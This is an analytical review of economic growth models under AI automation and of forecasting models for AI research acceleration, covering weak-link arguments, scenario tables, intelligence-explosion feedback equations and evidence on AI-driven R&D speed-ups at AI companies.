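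This result no longer holds if land is scarce, because people and robots then compete for something that nobody can make more of. Scarce land has much less effect on growth. In Trammell and Korinek's version, steady growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income going to inputs that cannot accumulate. Today those inputs are mainly labour and receive about two thirds of income, so technological progress of 1 per cent a year gives growth of 1.5 per cent. After full automation, only natural resources would remain, with a share of about 5 per cent, and the same progress would give growth of 20 per cent.

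The effect of automating research depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues for the whole economy. On that estimate, automating research alone could not sustain exponential growth with a constant population. If the population grew at 1 per cent a year, automating research would raise long-run growth from a third of 1 per cent to half of 1 per cent, after a temporary burst as more computing power went into research. The same data imply a feedback about 15 times stronger for semiconductors, enough for explosive growth if research needed only chips. AI's effect on AI research may be closer to the semiconductor case.

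None of the rows has a date. Trammell and Korinek decline to estimate how likely each one is, but they argue that full automation will probably come eventually, even if robots never get cheaper. As long as a machine that can do any job is possible at some price, wages in a growing economy will eventually exceed that price. Most of the current dispute is about whether this will take a few years or a few centuries.

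### Two accounts of an economy with AGI

Pascual Restrepo's 2025 paper *We Won't Be Missed* models perfect substitution. It assumes that computing power can do all economically valuable work. It distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, such as live performance, which a growing economy could do without. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Output then grows with computing power, and a worker's wage approaches the value of the computing power that could do the same job.

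For example, if the computing power needed to replace one worker could earn $50,000 a year elsewhere, the worker's wage would settle at about $50,000. If 100 people worked alongside enough computing power to replace 900, they would receive 10 per cent of total income. If the computing power grew enough to replace 9,900, their share would fall to 1 per cent, but their wage would stay the same.

The stable wage is the fragile part of this result because it requires that the computing power needed to replace a worker stop falling, and better software tends to reduce it. In a similar model by Trammell and Korinek, wages fall if robots improve much faster than technology in general. Restrepo's model also assumes that computing power can do every bottleneck task, including the physical ones, which sceptics dispute.

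The research group Epoch AI published its GATE model in 2025 to try to show how the economy would get there. In GATE, investment in chips and software increases the computing power available for AI, more computing power lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and automating tasks raises output, which pays for more investment. The model can therefore give dates for these changes. Trammell and Korinek cite it as one of two models in which AI takes over nearly all research within several years and rapid growth follows, but they warn that both have speculative elements.

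The most speculative of these is the amount of computing power needed to automate everything. Nobody has measured it, and the dates depend heavily on it. The loop also assumes that more computing power will eventually overcome whatever now keeps AI from doing a job. If the obstacle is a licensing law or a shortage of robot hands, the date will be wrong even if the estimate of computing power is right.

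### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect much slower change. They model production as a long list of tasks, and people and machines are perfect substitutes within each task. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is only 0.3, so output depends mostly on the tasks that improve most slowly, which they call weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of inverting matrices, which computers do very quickly, although people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

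Two kinds of evidence support a low elasticity between tasks. First, recent estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour range from about 0.3 to 0.7, and in this model the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because firms can also respond to prices by automating more tasks. Second, although computing power has increased enormously since 2000, the share of American business income that goes to computers and related equipment has fallen from about 4.3 to 3 per cent. A low elasticity would explain this fall, because the price of an input then drops proportionally faster than its quantity grows.

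Jones and Tonetti then apply the ceiling formula to software, which accounts for about 2 per cent of American output. Unlimited software would raise output by about 2 per cent if $\sigma$ is 0.5, and by less than 1 per cent if it is 0.3. They put all cognitive work at a third of output. If AI became infinitely productive at that work, the formula gives a gain of 19 per cent if $\sigma$ is 0.3 (the paper prints 18), while output would more than triple if $\sigma$ is 0.75.

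These figures assume that every displaced worker stays idle. If the people and equipment released from cognitive work were equally useful elsewhere, the remaining tasks would get 50 per cent more input, and output would rise by a factor of $(1-s)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$, a gain of 78 per cent instead of 19. Accountants can't quickly become good electricians, so the true gain should lie between the two. But the range shows how much the small estimate depends on holding the input to the remaining tasks fixed.

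Their full model lets workers move and lets automation spread. The productivity of machines at task $i$ is

$$\psi_i=Q^{\theta}f(i),$$

where $Q$ is the economy's stock of ideas, $\theta$ measures how much ideas improve machines, and $f(i)$ measures how well suited the task is to a machine. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research, which adds to $Q$. What happens in the end depends on $f$ for the last few tasks. If machines can eventually do them all, growth explodes. If people must always do 3 per cent of tasks, growth eventually sinks to the slow rate at which people improve.

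Jones and Tonetti set $\theta$ in two ways. If machines continue to improve as they have across American business since 1950, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than on the old trend. In this case, whether machines can eventually do every task makes almost no visible difference for about 75 years. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030, and explodes around 2060 if every task can be automated.

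The historical evidence behind these settings is weaker than the theory. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks had been automated and when. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people across American business. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum drops to 0.1 points. They put the gain in 2060 at 19 per cent in January 2026 and at 13 per cent two months later, and warned in both versions that the numbers could change.

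Some objections concern the form of the model. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) points out that a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task at once, whereas real inventors would concentrate on the bottlenecks, where the profits are. It also notes that the model cannot separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI cannot speed up AI research in particular. It suggests adding digital workers as a separate input that could grow much faster than the human workforce.

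The point about bottlenecks is the most damaging to the model, because the slow growth comes from the tasks that improve last. Adding digital workers would change the results less, since machines in the model can already replace people completely at any task they can do. The essay concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them. A version with directed invention could still predict slow growth if the remaining tasks are hard for machines at any price.

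A later blog post, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), mostly accepts the model's form but disputes its inputs. Its author expects robots to match typical workers at general labour around the end of this decade, whereas Jones and Tonetti's slow case implies the 2040s or later. The author forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, reads 13 per cent off Jones's fastest scenario for that year, and thinks the disagreement about robot timing explains nearly all of the difference.

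### One formula, different inputs

Some large disagreements arise even when everyone uses the same equation. For modest changes, economists often estimate AI's effect on productivity by multiplying a few numbers:

$$\Delta\ln \text{TFP}\approx s_L\times m\times d\times a.$$

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to all the labour and capital used to produce it. Here $s_L$ is labour's share of income, $m$ is the share of work that AI can affect, $d$ is the fraction of that work for which people use AI, and $a$ is the proportional gain when they do.

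Daron Acemoglu used a calculation of this kind to estimate that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. He assumed that firms would find AI worth using for about 4.6 per cent of tasks and that it would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14 per cent, which gives a productivity gain of 0.66 per cent over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of these empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year, roughly ten times as much. Better data from surveys of how many firms use AI and trials of how much time it saves could settle most of this dispute, but no survey of today's firms could settle the dispute about whether the last weak links will disappear.

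*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough exercise of this kind. It was published by the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI developer Anthropic. The paper runs one model at three settings, called modest, substantial and extreme change. The model divides workers into a cognitive group, with 62 per cent of American jobs, and everyone else, whose work AI does not affect directly. Some of the cognitive workers whom AI displaces look for jobs in the other group, and this search takes time and raises unemployment.

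| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Fraction of that work for which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results for the start of 2030** | | | |
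| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

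In the extreme setting, total labour income is almost the same as it would be without AI, so nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital. A transfer of about 9 per cent of output would restore the incomes of cognitive workers and still leave everyone else more than 20 per cent better off. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the settings and write that none of the three can yet be ruled out. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults about their expectations. Among those who answered every question, the median result was close to the substantial setting, though about 30 per cent of the public expect AI to save no time, even on tasks that suit it.

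Workers' outcomes also depend heavily on two inputs that are the same in all three settings: how quickly investors supply more capital when its return rises, and how fast cognitive wages can fall. In the extreme setting, average wages end up 9 per cent lower than without AI if investors supply capital slowly, and 30 per cent higher if the supply is unlimited. If cognitive wages adjust at once, they drop by 42 per cent and hardly any extra cognitive workers lose their jobs. If they adjust very slowly, they barely change, but 24 per cent of cognitive workers are unemployed.

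The formula also gives an estimate for the empty cell of the opening table, where AI progress stalls but the economy adopts AI quickly. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14 per cent of all work and people used it for about a tenth of that. If AI never improved but people used it for all of that 14 per cent, with a gain of 0.35 each time, productivity would be about 3 per cent higher in total. The 14 per cent is probably too low, because it counts only what people already do with AI, not everything it could do.

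The model has the same omissions in all three settings. AI does not improve robots, which is largely why Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030. Faster research adds well under 1 per cent to productivity even in the extreme setting, because research still depends on physical work and new ideas do not make AI itself better. Job losses also cannot reduce spending and so cause further job losses. In the government's Transformation Economy scenario, unemployed people stop spending and the economy stagnates. No choice of settings can produce that slump, so the model cannot be used to judge whether the scenario is plausible.

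Two of the paper's five writers helped to produce the other models in this section. Korinek co-wrote the review in which growth can become infinite, and Jones co-wrote the paper in which growth hardly changes for decades. In this paper they use a third model, with an elasticity of 0.5, because they want to study unemployment within four years. Economists evidently choose models by case, though they seldom publish a table of which model they use for which case.

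### Growth above 10 per cent

Several people in the AI industry expect far faster growth than the middle setting. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has spoken of 10 to 15 per cent growth a year, and an Anthropic researcher has advised people to allow for doublings of the economy in the 2030s. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) reply that growth above 10 per cent in the next 10 to 15 years is "extremely unlikely". They consider 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable baseline.

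Both economists expect AI's abilities to go on exploding. They also accept that a standard textbook model, with innocent-looking numbers, can produce explosive growth once machines replace labour. Their argument is that such models need five conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make, instead of turning to goods and services that still need people or scarce materials.
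3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the value.
5. Automated research makes technology itself advance explosively.

Moll and Imas also advise forecasters to think about the level of output before its growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by only 4.7 per cent a year. Growth of 16.6 per cent a year would make it ten times larger in 15 years and a hundred times larger in 30. People who find a doubling impressive may not realise how much more they are claiming when they predict double-digit growth.

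The second condition is the strongest part of the case because it can hold back growth even if the technology works. It applies the weak-links argument to consumer spending. When manufactured goods become almost free, people spend more of their income on nursing, teaching or housing. Those sectors then make up a larger share of the economy, so growth in the automated part has less and less effect on total growth.

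But not all five conditions are necessary. In Trammell and Korinek's table, automating production is enough to make growth accelerate, even without an explosion in research. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme setting, growth reaches 15.4 per cent in one year even though AI does only 30 per cent of all work, none of it physical, and research contributes almost nothing. The conditions are also related, because AI good enough to spread through the whole economy would probably be good enough to automate much research. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply five separate probabilities and conclude that the result must be tiny.

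Part of the disagreement disappears once the forecasts cover the same period. Suppose the extreme setting came true by 2030 and growth then returned to 2 per cent. Growth would have exceeded 15 per cent for a year but averaged only 3.9 per cent over the 15 years from 2026, slightly below Moll and Imas's baseline. Moll and Imas have also bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033. They would lose that bet in this scenario, although their view of the long run could still be correct. If they win, a forecast of 12 per cent growth could also have been right.

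The earlier blog post on weak links disputes Moll and Imas's first two conditions, and is more useful than any direct reply to them. The post argues that AI has learned to transfer skills between tasks, that tests show it rapidly catching up with people at cognitive work, and that robots now mainly need ordinary hardware engineering. Some tasks, such as caring for people with dementia, may be hard to automate, but the economy can expand without automating them. The remaining weak links would then be things like energy, and the elasticity would no longer matter.

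That last step goes too far, because a shortage of energy limits output in the same way as a shortage of workers. The elasticity stops mattering only if machines can produce more of whatever is scarce. They can probably keep producing more energy for a long time, since people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as reaches the Earth in sunlight, according to Trammell and Korinek. The evidence on robots is weaker. The post infers from progress on cognitive tests and two papers on robot dexterity that machines will match people at physical work by about 2030. A ten-year delay would push the post's forecast beyond most of the period that Moll and Imas discuss.

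In Trammell and Korinek's case where machines build machines but consumer goods still need people, the stock of machines can grow very fast. But if machines and people are complements in making consumer goods, consumption grows only as fast as people become more productive. Factories, power stations and data centres count towards measured output as soon as they are built, so double-digit growth in output would be possible for as long as investors kept paying for machines that mainly made more machines. This makes Moll and Imas's third condition at least as important as the arrival of robots.

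## Which model of AI progress applies if scaling continues, if AI automates research, or if a new approach is needed?

Most of the growth models in the last section take the pace of AI progress as an input. Forecasters estimate that pace with three kinds of model, each suited to a different assumption about AI research.

| Assumption | Model | What it gives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
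| Present methods keep improving as they have | Trend extrapolation from computing power, test scores or task length | A date for a chosen level of ability | Changes in whatever drives the trend |
| AI does much of the research that improves AI | A feedback model, in which better software does more research | A path that speeds up or slows down | Discoveries that more research of the same kind would not produce |
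| Present methods lack something essential | A broad prior, based on how long past discoveries took | A wide spread of dates | What happens after the discovery |

### Continuing the trend

Extrapolating a trend requires no theory of why AI improves. Early forecasters extrapolated the growth of computing power and used the human brain as their benchmark. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec forecast AGI for 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to a brain. Cotra counted better algorithms as extra computing power, since halving the operations a program needs has the same effect as doubling the speed of the chips. Forecasters call the combined quantity effective compute. The report gave a median date of 2050 for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution.

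Tom Davidson's 2023 model kept this kind of training requirement but let AI take over research tasks one by one, so progress sped up before AI could do everything. Davidson's own settings gave a date of 2040. Chips and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson expected, and the same model with newer data gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Comparisons with the brain mattered less once forecasters could measure AI systems on long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on software and research tasks, then estimates the task length at which an AI system succeeds 50% of the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure and reported that the length had been doubling about every seven months, and faster in 2024 and 2025. Later estimates of the doubling time range from four to seven months. Going from tasks that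 take a day to tasks that take a working year requires about eight doublings, which would take 32 months at the faster pace and 56 at the slower.

The forecaster also has to choose the shape of the curve. Epoch AI lists seven candidates for its own capability scores, including a straight line, a line with one bend, a power law and an exponential. For task length, the AI Futures Project prefers a curve steeper than an exponential. It reasons that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, so the measured length must at some point become infinite. If the first doubling took seven months and each later one took 10 per cent less time than the one before, that would happen after 70 months. The argument is reasonable, but past data provide very little evidence about when the steepening should start.

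Long tasks are also expensive to build and to time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Forecasters may therefore become unable to track the trend before it reaches the task lengths they care about.

### When AI does the research

A trend drawn against the calendar has no term for who does the research. A feedback model adds one. Let $A$ be the level of AI software, for example how much work a system does per unit of computing power, and let $S$ be research effort. Then

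$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=k\,S^{\lambda}A^{-\beta},$$

where $k$ is a constant, $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If people do the research and their number stays the same, growth slows as $A$ rises. But suppose AI systems do it on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient then does twice as much research, so $S$ is proportional to $A$, and

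$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}\propto A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

Growth accelerates if $\lambda/\beta$ is above 1 and slows if it is below 1, because the time $A$ takes to double is proportional to $A^{\beta-\lambda}$. With $\beta=1$ and a first doubling that takes six months, software becomes a thousand times better after ten doublings. If $\lambda$ is 1.2, this takes about three years, and the doubling time falls to a quarter of its initial value, because $2^{-0.2\times10}=1/4$. If $\lambda$ is 0.8, it takes about ten years, and the doubling time quadruples.

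With $\lambda$ at 1.2, growth is explosive as defined in the last section, and $A$ would become infinite in just under four years. Economists usually set $\lambda$ at 1 or below, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Whether growth speeds up or slows down still depends on the ratio. Values of 0.6 and 0.5 also give a ratio of 1.2, but ten doublings of $A$ would only halve the doubling time.

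Full automation of research is therefore not enough for an intelligence explosion. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" produce one. But if ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, progress will keep slowing even when machines design all their own successors.

### Experiments need chips too

Researchers, human or artificial, have to test their ideas, and in AI that takes computing power. If $E$ is the computing power available for experiments, a simple way to include it is

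$$S=A^{a}E^{1-a},$$

where $a$ is the weight on thinking and $1-a$ the weight on experiments. With $E$ fixed, growth accelerates only if $a\lambda/\beta$ exceeds 1. If the two matter equally, $\lambda/\beta$ has to exceed 2. The optimistic setting of $\lambda=1.2$ and $\beta=1$ then gives the opposite result: after ten doublings the doubling time is sixteen times as long as at the start, not a quarter.

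This formula sets the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments to 1. If the elasticity is below 1, the ceiling from the last section also applies to research. Beyond some point, more thinking adds almost nothing, and no value of $\lambda$ produces a lasting acceleration on fixed chips. The supply of chips then limits software's long-run growth rate to $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of $E$. If the elasticity is well above 1, AI can make up for scarce experiments with more thinking, and the original condition applies again.

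In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) found that thinking and computing power are strong substitutes in their baseline model. When they assumed that experiments must grow with the largest AI systems, the elasticity of substitution was near zero, meaning that one could barely replace the other. Which estimate applies depends on whether small experiments predict what will work in large systems. Whitfill and Wu had limited data on wages and research computing, so neither estimate is firm enough to rule out the other.

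### Estimates of the feedback

Current estimates of $\lambda/\beta$ lie on both sides of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the ratio at 1.07 when $A$ stands for efficiency, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Feedback would fade quickly at the lower end of that interval and be explosive at the upper end.

Tadepalli also drops the assumption that AI can do every research task. In this version, people must do a share of the tasks, and the share shrinks as software improves. If $\alpha$ is the share that AI can do and $\sigma$ is the elasticity between tasks, research can never exceed

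$$(1-\alpha)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

times what the people could do alone. With Tadepalli's $\sigma$ of 0.61, the ceiling is about 6 when AI can do half of the tasks and about 370 when it can do 90 per cent. Self-sustaining acceleration requires both that efficiency improve fast enough and that this ceiling rise fast enough. The ceiling seems the easier condition to meet. Its return, which must also exceed 1, is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

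Both conditions held in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so this figure is too high if computing power is a serious constraint. Doubt about how fast efficiency has improved so far accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs combined. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

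That history is hard to establish. Tadepalli notes that existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) mention that the training time needed to match the 2019 system GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 by 2026, so efficiency doubled about every nine months. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small systems with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency doubled about every 13 months.

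Patel and Han's result also raises the question of whether the feedback model's simple equation, which has no term for data, needs one. If most progress comes from better data, it matters whether automated researchers can produce that data themselves or a company has to buy it from people.

Cunningham and colleagues test the condition differently, by estimating how much AI research productivity rises with each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI test scores into one scale. Acceleration sustains itself if each point raises productivity by at least 15 per cent. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the rise has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9 per cent compounds to a 2.4-fold rise in productivity and 15 per cent to a fourfold rise. They published the estimate in September 2026,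 called the calculation rough, and added that the feedback appeared to be strengthening.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published its AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model combines a trend with a feedback loop and has three stages.

The first stage ends with an "automated coder", an AI that can replace a leading company's entire coding staff. The model extrapolates METR's task lengths to the length the forecaster thinks an automated coder would require. It plots them against effective compute instead of calendar time, so a shortage of chips slows the projected growth and help from AI speeds it up. The second stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. In the third stage, people no longer contribute, and either AI improves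 itself to superintelligence within months or its progress slows until more chips are available.

Users can change the parameters, the most important of which include the task length an automated coder needs, whether successive doublings of task length get easier, how much experiments limit progress, how quickly AI gains taste, and how fast ideas get harder to find. Data inform some parameters, and the rest are intuitive guesses. The two lead forecasters, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, chose different settings and then adjusted the results by judgement.

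| Median date for an automated coder | Lifland | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the forecaster's own settings | Late 2030 | 2029 |
| After adjustment by judgement | Mid-2032 | 2030 |

Lifland moved the date back mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for data shortages. The choice of curve affects the date more than this adjustment does. When Kokotajlo changed only the curve, replacing the steepening one with a plain exponential, the date moved from 2029 to 2034. With an exponential that doubled every four months, as task lengths had done recently, it moved to 2030.

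The model's developers measure the feedback by whether improvements in taste alone could make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. At their median settings, each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the one before. Doublings get faster in 38 per cent of simulations, and in 17 per cent they shorten at least as sharply as in the model behind *AI 2027*, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the notation above, the ratio between successive doubling times is $2^{\beta/\lambda-1}$, so the new median corresponds to a $\lambda/\beta$ of about 0.8 and the old model to about 2. A fast takeoff is still possible with slow feedback, because the supply of chips keeps growing. With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26 per cent chance that superintelligence follows the automated coder within a year. Lifland's own estimate is 30 per cent.

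The median date for full automation of coding is up to five years later than in the model that the group used for *AI 2027*. Changes to the model explain more of this delay than new evidence does. About two of the five years come from giving AI a smaller effect on research before it can do all the coding, partly because the earlier model ignored diminishing returns. Its developers had in effect set $\beta$ to zero without realising it. Another year comes from adding experiments as an input.

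*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (Kwa, 2026) reduces the AI Futures Model to eight parameters and gets a similar date. The date is therefore less likely to depend on some obscure component, but the similar result doesn't test the assumptions the two models share. In a RAND review of forecasters' positions, Sarma and colleagues criticize the influential models in this field for lacking independent validation. Kokotajlo trusts the AI Futures Model less on takeoff than on dates. In December 2025, he thought that arguments about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about the parameters, and he expected little new evidence on takeoff within a year.

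### If something is missing

Many sceptics think present methods lack an essential ingredient. Kokotajlo considers two candidates plausible: the ability to keep learning after training, and the ability to learn from as few examples as people need. Neither extrapolating test scores nor modelling a feedback loop can predict when a discovery will happen if nobody knows how to make it.

What remains is a prior based on how long researchers have looked. Laplace's rule of succession treats every yearly chance of success, from 0 to 100 per cent, as equally likely at the outset. After $n$ years without success, the chance of success within the next $m$ years is

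$$P=\frac{m}{n+m+1}.$$

If the search began in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College gave AI its name, it has lasted 70 years, and the rule gives a 12 per cent chance of success in the next ten. If it began in 2012, when deep learning took off, the chance is 40 per cent. The forecaster has to choose the starting year, so the result mostly reflects that choice. The rule also doesn't describe how AI would progress after the discovery. Kokotajlo suspects that a later discovery would lead to a faster takeoff, because so many chips would already be available, but this hunch has not yet been turned into a model.

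Automated research could also shorten the search for a new approach. If researchers had a 2 per cent chance each year of finding it, and AI let them do ten years of searching in one, the chance would rise to 18 per cent a year. This holds only if a shortage of researchers is delaying the discovery. If researchers need results from very large experiments, or are looking in the wrong place, the increase would be much smaller. A forecaster who believes a new approach is needed therefore still needs an opinion about automated research.

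### Acceleration at Anthropic

The evidence that Kokotajlo had not expected arrived in November 2026. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the company was probably improving its systems on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

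The main public evidence of acceleration is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 with the method of analysis, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' systems are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

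*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much AI must be speeding up AI research if METR's assessment is right. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Ability depends on software and training compute, so if ability improves twice as fast with no extra growth in compute, software must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments contribute equally to software progress, labour must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find at the faster pace, which raises the present figure to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

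If labour and experiments were strong complements, with an elasticity of 0.5 and equal shares, even unlimited labour could no more than double research effort on a given stock of chips. That is barely enough for the low end of Cotra's range, so if AI caused most of the acceleration, the strictest version of the computing bottleneck is probably wrong at present scales. But Cotra's assumption of equal contributions makes runaway feedback harder, since $\lambda/\beta$ would have to exceed 2 if AI labour rose only in proportion to software and the supply of chips stayed fixed. The naive extrapolation works only if AI labour rises more than in proportion to software or there are many more chips.

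*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, suggests instead that Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced systems trained to reason at length. Nobody credits coding agents with that change, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, and the trend was roughly straight both before and after. This explanation fits the public scores at least as well as METR's does, and it would make the acceleration a one-time increase in the rate of progress. METR had internal evidence that nostalgebraist lacked, so its attribution deserves more weight than the public scores alone would justify, but the question remains open.

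Even if METR's attribution is correct, a doubled rate of progress does not show that $\lambda/\beta$ exceeds 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. Suppose AI has doubled the pace of software progress, so that efficiency now doubles every four and a half months instead of nine. In the simple feedback model with $\beta=1$, growth a year later would be about 60 per cent faster if $\lambda$ were 1.2, and about 27 per cent slower if it were 0.8. The gap between those outcomes is only slightly wider than METR's interval for the present. The assessment favours models in which AI contributes heavily to research, but it cannot yet distinguish an explosion from a temporary acceleration.

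Anthropic's position is similarly cautious. Its safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has doubled the speed of progress, and Cotra thought METR's report showed that the company had crossed it. Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended securities filing on 10 November, but it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future systems, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

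### OpenAI's loss curve

Later that month OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published a measure that companies usually keep secret. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which an AI system learns to predict text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the system gave to the $i$-th piece of text that actually came next. Pachocki's figures for a sample of OpenAI's own code are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a system that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right continuation rose from 37 to 40 and then to 47 per cent.

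*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to data on 13 systems. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Under the usual scaling laws, steady growth in computing power produces smaller and smaller falls in loss, so extrapolating from compute alone would not have predicted this acceleration.

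The factor of seven depends heavily on the slow progress of the earlier years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. From GPT-3.5 to the system at 0.76, loss fell by roughly 0.06 a year on average, and the recent pace is about three times that. Mowshowitz also reports doubts about whether the figures are comparable, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and about the small sample of code.

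gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the bend needs no help from AI at all. On this account OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated human research and spare computing power at once. If so, the fall in loss should slow when the backlog runs out, whereas strong feedback would keep it steep or make it steeper. Pachocki expects more: AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. With less than a year of data after the bend, both accounts fit. The curve counts against forecasters who took the flat years as proof that scaling had hit a wall, and favours a trend that can bend over one that cannot. It is weaker evidence for feedback than METR's assessment, because it contains nothing about who did the research.

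Loss also doesn't measure what AI systems gain from the second stage of training, in which they practise tasks and learn from the results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI systems, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, also includes a falling loss curve for Anthropic and notes that loss leaves out this second stage. A forecaster who extrapolated only loss through 2024 and 2025 would have seen almost no progress, although AI systems improved rapidly in that period.

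Neither company's data measure the abilities that Kokotajlo thought might be missing, since a system can predict code very well and still be unable to learn a new job from a few weeks of experience. The results in mathematics are a bigger problem for sceptics because they make it hard to argue that present methods cannot produce new ideas, at least in a field where a computer can check an answer without running an experiment.

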